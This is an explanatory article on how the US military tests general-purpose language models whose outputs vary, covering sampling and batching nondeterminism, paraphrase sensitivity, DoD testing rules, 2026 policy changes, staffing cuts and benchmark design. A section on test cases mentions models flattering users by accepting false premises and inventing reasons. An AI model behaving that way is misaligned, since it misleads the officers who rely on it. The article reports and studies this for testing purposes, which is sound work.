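# How militaries test general-purpose AI models whose outputs vary

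## How the US military tests systems, and why a general-purpose model is different to test

Militaries use test and evaluation during procurement to find out whether a system does what its buyers asked for and whether troops can use it in war. The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has a set sequence of tests and several offices that run and check them. DoD developed this sequence to test aircraft, ships, missiles and radars, which have written specifications and change little between tests.

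Large language models fit that sequence badly. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. It is general-purpose, so one model can draft letters, write code and summarise reports without being built separately for each job. It can give different answers to the same request, which engineers call nondeterminism. It can also fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and could still do so even if it always gave the same answer to the same request.

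The Pentagon is already buying systems of this kind. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (models connected to tools that take a series of actions towards a goal) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced the network, and ask how much confidence current test methods can justify in such a system.

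### From a requirement to a decision to field

DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that every part of the Pentagon must follow, sets the rules for the later part of the sequence. Live fire testing uses real weapons and other threats to find out what a system can survive or destroy. An air-defence radar is a good first example to follow through the sequence.

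Testing starts with a requirement. For example, a radar must detect an aircraft with a radar cross-section (a measure of how large a target appears on radar) of one square metre at 150 kilometres, on at least nine scans out of ten. The program manager, who runs the purchase and its budget, sets up a working group of testers, users, intelligence staff and technical experts. The group checks that each requirement is measurable and writes the master test plan, which sets out the methods, timelines, costs and responsible organisations.

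Developmental testing runs while engineers are still changing the design. The manufacturer and government engineers look for faults and compare the radar with its specification. The Pentagon's developmental test office, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, approves the test strategy in some of the largest programs. In the other programs it oversees, it analyses the test data and advises the official who makes the decision.

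In operational testing, trained operators use the radar instead of engineers. The tests assess whether a unit with this radar can do its job (effectiveness) and whether the unit can keep the radar running and staffed (suitability). A radar can meet its specification and still fail on both. Each military service has an operational test agency, which gives the operators a production-representative radar and sends targets past it in conditions as close to combat as the agency can arrange, with jamming and cyber attack where these apply. The manufacturer's staff may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment.

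The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) supervises this stage for programs on its oversight list. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025. The office must approve the test plan before an operational test of a listed program can begin. If required data are missing, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. The office analyses the data independently of the service's agency and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Under the instruction, a major program cannot move beyond low-rate initial production until they have received the office's report on its initial operational test.

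An acquisition official decides whether to produce or field the radar. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, and from the decision to field, which weighs that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. A system that tested poorly can therefore still go into service if the official considers the other factors important enough.

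The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supports testing by issuing guidance and methods for AI and working with the two test offices on shared tools. The Pentagon has a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, but it excludes generative AI, the class that includes language models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from February 2024, divides the work into four kinds of evaluation: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use that system, and the whole in representative missions against realistic adversaries.

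### A report summariser in place of the radar

Suppose the same steps are applied to a different system, a language model that summarises intelligence reports for a headquarters. Each morning a watch officer asks what changed overnight in the northern sector. Software searches several thousand stored reports, picks the passages that seem relevant, and gives them to the model with the question, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes a one-page summary. Ten minutes later, a second officer types the same question and gets a different summary.

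Test agencies are used to systems whose results vary. Noise in the radar's receiver can hide a target on one scan but not the next, so the requirement is to detect it on nine scans out of ten. Testers send the target past often enough to estimate the detection rate. But the summariser's output varies for at least five reasons, and its testers control only some of them.

The most familiar reason is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

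$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token has a probability of 64% at $T = 1$, 87% at $T = 0.5$ and 45% at $T = 2$. So at $T = 1$, more than one draw in three picks a different token. The model uses each chosen token when it computes the probabilities for the next, so one different word near the top of a summary can change the rest. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a tester who controls the model, the input, the hardware and the generator's starting value (its seed) can replay a run exactly.

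Batching is harder to control. A server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The server's software chooses the order of addition partly by batch size, so other users' requests can slightly change the token scores behind the watch officer's summary. These changes can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, but they have no effect when one token is far ahead.

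The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as calling this varying load "the primary reason" that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect on token probabilities, measured across several kinds of processor, was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a summary of ambiguous intelligence, the tokens in this middle range may well include the ones an officer cares about, such as "probable" or "possible".

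The other three sources of variation lie outside the arithmetic. A vendor can update the model or its servers without announcing the change, and Hydari and Iqbal note that customers of a managed service usually cannot remove the resulting differences by setting a seed. The store of reports also changes, so the same question asked at six o'clock and at seven puts different text in front of the model, and the second run is not strictly a repeat of the test. Finally, some systems retain notes from earlier sessions, so if an officer corrects the summariser on Monday, Thursday's summary may differ. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent with this kind of memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

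### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical outputs. The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time. Batching, vendor changes, retrieval and memory can still change the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how batching alone can do this, with the same prompt yielding different text at temperature zero depending on whether a server processes it alone or alongside other requests.

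How much this matters in practice depends a good deal on the task. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for agents, reports variation at the low end of the range. It ran a 1,540-question test six times on a small hosted model at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs were 0.84 percentage points apart, or 13 questions. Two runs can differ on many more questions than that and still score this close, because gains and losses cancel. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, similarly suggests that temperature zero greatly reduces variation, and that what remains is in the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability.

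Agents' results vary more, because each step feeds into the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of three coding models, each tested in two agent programs and at two temperatures, ten times over on 500 software repair tasks. A single configuration's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across its ten repeats. At temperature zero, one model solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst repeat and 25.2% on its best. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread and sometimes increased it. Pairs of runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. The three models are small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest systems, but an agent's steps feed into one another whatever the size of the model.

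Two of their results bear on any test plan that simply specifies temperature zero. For one model, the setting cut the share of solved tasks from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chose zero for the sake of repeatable results would have measured a worse system than the one users get. (For another model the change made no significant difference, so this is something to check case by case.)

The temperature setting may also be unavailable. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and some of these reject a temperature setting or ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, documents both cases. OpenAI's interface returns an error. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting, but it has no effect. Two identical requests at "zero" produced the same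 correct answer through derivations that differed token by token. A test report could therefore state in good faith that every run took place at temperature zero when the setting had never been applied.

An organisation that runs its own servers can make a model give exactly the same output each time it receives the same input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that keeps the arithmetic the same however requests are batched, but slows the model by about 34% on average. Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version slowed it by 61.5%. A headquarters that rents its model from a vendor depends on the vendor to accept this slowdown.

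### How far two summaries can differ

The open literature appears to contain no run-to-run measurements of a military report summariser. The nearest equivalent is a commercial one, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026), which gave eight leading models the same 100 customer-support records and asked each model the same three questions, ten times each. One question was about the top five reasons customers write in, which is close to the watch officer's request about patrols.

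They measured how far the list of themes changed between two runs. If the runs return $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, and $M$ of these match in meaning, the churn is

$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

so that 0 means the same themes and 1 means none in common. The steadiest model scored 0.616 and the least steady 0.877. With five themes per answer, a churn of 0.6 means that two themes out of five survived a second asking.

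Some of that churn comes from wording, because an automatic comparison of theme names decides what counts as a match. For one model on 1,000 records, churn was 0.44 under a lenient matching rule and 0.81 under a strict one. Even the lenient figure is high for a list that somebody will use to set priorities. With a prompt that demanded standard labels and stable boundaries, Claude Opus 4.8 still had a churn of 0.765 on 1,000 records, and when a theme appeared in both runs, its two counts differed by about a quarter.

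When the same model used a fixed list of themes, to which software had already assigned the records, churn fell sharply to 0.104 and the counts for matching themes stopped changing. A headquarters could use a fixed list of event types in the same way, but an event of a new type would have no place on the list, and a summary that omitted it would do so every morning. Bagal and colleagues measured only stability and do not claim that the steadier answers were better.

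Whether variation is a fault depends on what varies. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a guide for defence testers, expects a system to be consistently right or consistently wrong on simple tasks such as defining a term, but expects its summaries to differ from run to run. That need not be a problem, since a complex topic has many good summaries, but the system must not flip between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Two summaries that order the same events differently meet this requirement, but they fail it if one omits an armoured column that the other includes.

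Agents doing office work show the second kind of flip. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. Another model scored 0.10 on three attempts in a row, so it was consistent but failed every time. This example was selected, so it is weak evidence of average performance.

### Failures that remain when every answer repeats

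If the headquarters runs its own servers, uses the slower software, freezes the report store and clears the memory, the same question will return exactly the same page, but two kinds of problem remain.

A general-purpose model's answer can depend on how a question is worded. An officer would treat "Which units moved north overnight?" and "Did any units go north last night, and which?" as the same question, but a model receives them as different inputs. Even a model that gives the same answer every time to each wording can answer the two differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. Average accuracy changed only modestly between phrasings, so a tester who looked only at the average would have thought the models were stable. On many individual questions, however, models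 switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

More accurate models do seem to be less sensitive to rewording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a strong correlation (0.79) between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases among larger models, but warns that a high average score does not ensure consistency in any particular model. Sensitivity to paraphrase is also easier to test for than problems testers don't know about, because they can write paraphrases in advance.

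The deeper difficulty is that the system may meet a task, or a combination of circumstances, that no tester thought of. Military testers design tests around factors, the variables that may affect a result, and levels, the values that each factor takes in the test. O'Brien listed both for a document-retrieval system much like the summariser. Nine of her factors are file type, scan quality, source, typing errors, the order in which a question puts its facts, whether the answer is in the store at all, and the user's expertise, workload and available time. At the levels she names, these nine give 23,040 combinations, not counting differences in the documents' subject matter. She says that a full test becomes infeasible even for the simplest such system, and that evaluators must set priorities.

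A large number of combinations does not by itself prevent useful testing. Radars have many factors too, and statisticians have long known how to learn about a big space from a small, well-chosen part of it. But for a general-purpose model, the list of factors has no natural end. Her entry on the order of facts comes from the "reversal curse", which researchers described in 2023. A model that has learned that A is B may be unable to say what B is. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that into a test plan before somebody had come across it. Richard and colleagues say that established methods do not need a list of every possible behaviour, but do need the space of behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Repeating a test more often gives more precise results for the known part of that space, but no information about the rest.

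### What the radar's test plan has and the summariser's lacks

| Part of the plan | Radar | Report summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | One square metre at 150 km, nine scans out of ten | An accurate, useful summary, with no physical unit to measure it in |
| Conditions | Range, height, speed, weather, clutter, jamming | Any question about any report, in any wording |
| Inference between test points | Physics of the echo | No known law |
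| Correct answer | Position recorder on the target aircraft | Expert judgement, with many acceptable answers |
| Test article | One radar in a fixed configuration | A model, a changing report store and perhaps a memory |

In most of these rows, the summariser has a weaker version of what the radar has. A headquarters can narrow "useful" down to something like "mentions every reported movement of a battalion or larger", and it can restrict who asks and about what. But the summariser has no counterpart to the third row. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of range, so a target at half the distance returns sixteen times the signal. If the radar detects an aircraft at 150 kilometres, engineers have good grounds to expect it to detect the same aircraft at 120 in the same conditions, even though nobody flew that test. Clutter and jamming complicate this in known ways. Success on Tuesday's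 reports doesn't give similar grounds to expect the summariser to succeed on Wednesday's, and the paraphrase results show that a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Older AI testing gives limited help because the correct answer, which testers call the oracle, is missing. As of early 2024, CDAO's shared test tools covered only models on their own, starting with image classification and object detection. An image classifier, like the radar, can be checked against a fact, such as whether there is a ship in the photograph. There is no such fact to check a summary against. Its value depends partly on what the officer does after reading it, and CDAO's slides include the lesson that evaluating the human and the system as one unit has become even more vital with generative AI.

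Testers have to choose how to run the test article, a choice they don't face with the radar. They can fix the model version, freeze the reports and clear the memory, which makes runs comparable, but the system the watch officer uses next month will be different. Or they can leave everything live, but then they will struggle to tell whether a changed answer came from the model, the vendor or the night's reports. Hydari and Iqbal recommend doing both, using frozen, seeded runs to trace where a difference came from and repeated runs of the live system to measure how often it succeeds and in what ways it fails.

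## US rules and test offices: what is required, waived and cut

The Pentagon has a detailed manual for testing AI, but a paragraph on its third page excludes the watch officer's summariser. The manual is still worth following because it shows what the Pentagon requires of the AI systems it does know how to test. Since the manual came out, the Pentagon's leaders have ordered much faster deployment of language models, created a board that can waive many requirements, and roughly halved the staff of the office that wrote it.

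### What the manual requires of other AI

The operational test office wrote *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to every part of the Department of Defense. The manual adds duties for AI to the general instruction on operational testing that governed the radar. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples that people have labelled.

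Software that finds ships in satellite photographs is a typical case. The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers keep a set of photographs that the developers never see. They measure accuracy, precision (the share of the model's "ship" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real ships it finds). They also test the complete system with its operators to learn whether an operator can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves oddly and react in time.

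These duties continue after the system enters service. The program manager must set the criteria that will trigger new tests, and the test strategy must list the measures that testers will repeat as sensors, data and threats change. The test organisations must also support monitoring, including automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the model if the current one starts to fail.

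Much of this would suit the summariser, especially the work with operators and the monitoring. But precision and recall need a known right answer for every item, which the summariser lacks. A contract for a custom-built ship finder can reasonably require access to training data, but companies that rent out general-purpose models seldom share theirs. The manual also treats randomness mainly as a feature of training, where the same data can produce a different model each time. The summariser's outputs vary after training, when the same finished model answers the same question more than once.

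Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI "and other advanced types of AI", and commits the Pentagon to updating the manual when test procedures for them mature. Yet the manual elsewhere requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The drafters evidently had language models in mind but were not ready to make any procedure for testing them compulsory.

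Despite the exclusion, a program that buys a language model through the normal acquisition system still falls under the general instruction, which requires a working group, a test plan and an operational test. But the manual, which might have specified how often to repeat a question or what to do when the vendor changes the model, does not apply.

The promised update does not seem to have come. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an essay published in the defence magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026, complained that the operational test office had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The essay reports that US Central Command had already used Anthropic's model Claude in combat, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, during Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day campaign of strikes. Together, Claude and Maven generated and prioritised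 roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### Guidance where there is no manual

The Pentagon relies mostly on advice for testing generative AI. Program managers can ignore both CDAO's 2024 slides and the February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems without breaking any rule.

The Pentagon also has a body of principles it calls Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces its history. A February 2020 memorandum adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting them into practice, and a 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 pieces of work.

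The manual makes the principles compulsory for the ship finder, because the test strategy has to show how the system meets them. A language model falls outside the manual, so the principles apply to it only through memoranda. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the department has signalled that its staff should implement the 2021 tenets, but "it's not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026, republished from NPR).

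The government may get better testing tools before it gets better rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness, the software that connects a model to benchmarks, runs them and records the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, they also wanted methods for building benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels, and a way to measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Proposals were due by 24 March. The government could use such a harness to check vendors' claims itself, but the call does not require any program to use it.

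### The January 2026 strategy

Thirteen months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the Pentagon could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. The order requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy models this quickly, but does not strictly require it to put every new model into service within a month. To finish before a deployment on that schedule, testers have at most 30 days from each model's public release.

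Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate blockers in test and evaluation, data sharing, contracting, hiring and the authority to operate (the security approval a system needs before it may run on a government network). He also wrote that officials should approach questions of risk "as if we were at war".

The memorandum also requires CDAO to measure deployment speed and cycle time for seven "pace-setting projects" and report on them every month. The seven include Agent Network, the battle-management project launched in June, and GenAI.mil, which is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. CDAO must also rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, and funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Hegseth ordered CDAO to build benchmarks for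 only one quality, "objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

Usage is a poor measure of reliability. The summariser could score well on usage because it saves officers an hour every morning, even if it sometimes left out an armoured column. A good measure of mission impact could detect the omission, but only if someone already knew about the column.

Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that models improve too quickly for the Pentagon to work with ones that are months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.) On this view, an old, well-tested model can be more dangerous than a new one, because the new one makes fewer mistakes or because an adversary already has something better. He also proposed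 finding faults differently, by putting systems in operators' hands, collecting feedback within days and pushing out corrections.

That method should work well for faults that operators can see, such as a crash or a summary that contradicts itself. It works much less well for omissions, because an officer who reads a fluent summary that leaves out one report will see nothing wrong and send no feedback.

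### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement not in statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials for immediate resolution. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, reported in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon now treats barriers such as testing and security approval as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

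Congress has written some operational testing into law, and the board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements. But the Pentagon wrote Manual 5000.101, so in principle the board could waive most of what the manual adds to the law. The manual lets the operational test office approve exceptions for programs on its oversight list, while the January memorandum gives a waiver power to a board under a different official. The memorandum leaves open whose decision prevails if they disagree.

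Public accounts of the board do not appear to name any requirement that it has waived. War on the Rocks credits the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but lists no waived test. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether the board removed only duplicate paperwork or let models into service without tests that they would once have needed.

At least one blocker remained after the board's first months. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, ordered a study of how the Pentagon can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will examine whether a common security approval is feasible. It will also consider how the Pentagon should organise its software engineering, including whether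 to create a new defence agency, and how it should govern the management of AI models. Congress had already asked for work on the organisational question in section 907 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy.

### A presidential order on assurance

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, puts more weight on testing than Hegseth's memorandum does. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. It binds the agencies but gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

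Its assurance clause requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. Under its definitions, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The paraphrase failures in the first section, where a model answers one wording correctly and another wrongly, are robustness failures in this sense, and a reliability test that used only one wording would miss them.

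The same clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers of rented models cannot prevent such changes on their own. If agencies enforce the clause, a vendor could no longer replace the model behind the summariser without telling anyone. The clause's effect will depend largely on what counts as material. A change to the server software that shifts a few token probabilities might not qualify, although it can still change an answer.

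The memorandum required standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to two White House officials for review. After review, the methods are to be published only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification, so the agencies could meet the deadline without any outside tester seeing them.

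The planned AI test range is further off. The memorandum calls for a roadmap on computing resources within 90 days, by 3 September, and the roadmap "should include" establishing a range, subject to available funds. The range would still have to be funded and built after the roadmap is complete. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include test and evaluation arrangements.

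An essay in War on the Rocks criticises the President's memorandum for failing to identify an office responsible for assurance or to direct money to it. The published text mostly supports this criticism. It assigns the writing of test methods to the NSA and others, but it does not choose an office to carry out the tests. The essay also says the memorandum mandates deployment within one month, but the published text calls for frontier models "without delay", and the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

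### Who is left to do the testing

The operational test office and CDAO's Responsible AI staff are the two offices best placed to assess language models independently, and both have shrunk. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to carry out the change, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The essay is critical of the cuts and argues for more testing capacity.

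After a program is removed from the list, the service's own agency can still run an operational test. But the program no longer needs the office's approval of its test plan, and the office no longer analyses the data independently, so the people left to check the service's work are mostly in the service itself.

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg also moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the stated reason was to carry out the White House's instruction "to drive AI adoption" within the department.

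One under secretary now oversees the developmental test office, the office that issues guidance on testing AI, and the board that can waive test requirements. The same official is also responsible for the speed of deployment. A single official can settle a dispute between testers and developers in a week, while separate offices might take months. But nobody in that chain is independent of the deployment schedule. The operational test office is outside the chain and reports to the Secretary and to Congress, so the loss of half its staff is more serious than it would be if the other offices were independent too.

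The testers' workload has meanwhile grown. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having several vendors protects the Pentagon from depending on any one of them, which is among the aims of the President's memorandum, but it also means more models to test. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 a year, or about one every eleven days.

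### What the auditors found

GAO's October 2026 report covers Responsible AI as a whole, not only testing. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring after its move, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). War on the Rocks adds that the division had begun to build clearer test processes in the spring, then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

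The shortage has had visible effects. Of the 64 pieces of work in the 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council where different parts of the Pentagon share advice on Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said other priorities, including guidance for generative AI, had got in the way. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said they had run into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

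GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included systems for target recognition, surveillance and tactical decisions. A majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the six tenets. Officials on four projects said the requirements did not align with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

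The last of these figures is probably less bad than it sounds, because testing is meant to find risks before deployment. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because monitoring is the main defence against a system that changes after its tests. Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan for the AI systems it covers. Still, GAO selected only ten projects from a department that reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and Czyz told NPR (in an article republished by KJZZ) that some were at an early stage, so the answers show that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

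The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also asked lawmakers to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations. GAO still lists one of these as open, that CDAO should make somebody responsible for defining who belongs to the AI workforce, although the Pentagon produced a plan for it in August 2024. Without that definition, it is hard to say how many people the Pentagon has who can test a language model, or how many it needs.

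### Whether testing slows adoption

Both sides of this argument want the military to adopt AI quickly, but they disagree about what is slowing adoption. Hegseth blames procedure. In the SpaceX speech, he said "Our enterprise currently operates on staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and called that unacceptable. In his memorandum, the President likewise blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, and adds that competitors are fielding their own military AI with little regard for human oversight.

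Critics answer that adoption depends on trust. A War on the Rocks article accepts that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but argues that operators will bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, so a shorter evaluation can slow adoption. GAO similarly presents Responsible AI as a way to help troops adopt systems "quickly and confidently". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI.

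Each side is probably right about some systems. If officers can easily check a tool's output, they will soon learn how far to trust it, and a long test beforehand adds little. When they can't check it, the critics' argument has a weakness too, because officers may over-trust an untested model instead of distrusting it. The essay itself says that people's tendency to over-trust machines that write fluently and give precise coordinates is well documented. An untested model might therefore spread quickly, which would be worse than officers distrusting it.

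There is little evidence to settle the matter for particular systems, partly because the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. The most recent public test data that War on the Rocks found for Maven are from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures predate the campaign in which Maven and Claude produced 1,000 targets in a day, and no later public figures show whether the gap has closed.

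## Defining tasks, scoring answers and building military benchmarks

A test agency that wants its own figures for the watch officer's summariser, rather than the vendor's, has to do most of the work before running the model. Its testers choose the tasks that matter to the headquarters, break them into measurable parts, write test cases and decide what counts as a correct answer. They can then score the output and report how the scores change with the conditions.

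### From a mission task to a test case

The task "summarise last night's reports" is too broad to test. O'Brien recommends starting from what users do, splitting each task into the mental operations it needs, and ranking those by difficulty. She suggests Bloom's revised taxonomy as one way to rank them. It comes from education research and runs from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. For the summariser, finding the report of a bridge crossing is near the bottom of the scale. Noticing that two reports describe the same convoy is harder, and deciding which of two conflicting reports to trust more is harder still. Each level gets its own evaluation question, so the results can show that a model finds reports but fails to reconcile them.

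A test case for the convoy problem might contain 40 reports, two of which describe the same 11 lorries seen from different villages. The question is how many lorries moved south, and the correct answer is 11. A summary that counts the lorries twice and gives 22 fails, however well written it is.

The testers can be certain of the answer here because they planted it, but invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones. They could instead use reports from a real night whose events investigators later confirmed. Those reports would be realistic, but the answer key would be only as reliable as the investigation.

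O'Brien also wants test cases where the right answer is unwelcome. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can make a model too ready to agree with its user, a fault called sycophancy. She proposes prompts whose correct answer is "no", prompts that contain a false claim, and prompts with exceptions such as "other than". She also proposes asking about topics that the testers have kept out of the document store, where the right answer is "I don't know". In a prompt with a false claim, an officer might ask why a brigade withdrew when it never moved. If the model invents a reason, the officer is unlikely to notice the error because he already believed the brigade had withdrawn.

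### Choosing which conditions to vary

In a designed experiment, testers vary the conditions deliberately instead of accepting whatever conditions arise. Beyond the nine factors in the first section, O'Brien lists military jargon, the number of instructions in a prompt, tables, maps, footnotes, and the number of documents the model must combine to answer. She would also add distractors to the store, such as obsolete reports or reports about a different unit. Where possible, testers should write cases in pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a typing error.

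Testers don't need to run every combination. Seven yes-or-no factors make $2^7 = 128$ combinations, but a standard fractional design uses only 16 of them. Each factor is "yes" in eight and "no" in eight, which is enough to estimate its separate effect. The design assumes that factors seldom combine in complicated ways, which may well be untrue of language models. For example, a false claim in the question might do harm only when the store also contains an old report that supports it and the officer is too rushed to check. O'Brien therefore also includes unscripted sessions, in which users do as they like and testers label the conditions afterwards.

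### Four kinds of dataset, and what the vendor's model has already read

Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's manual for testing other kinds of AI, distinguishes training, validation, test and independent test datasets. For the ship finder, engineers adjust the model on the training photographs, then use the validation photographs to compare versions and choose settings. If they try fifty versions and keep the best, some of its lead will be luck on those photographs, so they measure that version once on test photographs that played no part in the choice. But a developer who changes the model after a poor test result and tests it again is using the test set as another validation set. Government testers therefore hold an independent test set that the developer never sees.

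When a military rents a language model, the vendor controls the first three sets and seldom discloses what is in them. Such models are trained on much of the public internet, so the training data may include any published test question and its answer. Testers call this contamination, and it inflates scores.

Outsiders can only partly check whether a model has memorised test material. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *WARBENCH*, a benchmark of 136 battlefield scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. They gave models the opening of a scenario and looked for continuations that matched the historical record. They also ran a statistical test for memorised text, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and removed any scenario that failed. Closed models don't expose those probabilities in enough detail, so only the open models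 took this test. The three closed models ranked highest for compliance with the law of war. They are also the most capable models, so their ranking isn't evidence of memorisation, but nobody outside the vendors can rule it out.

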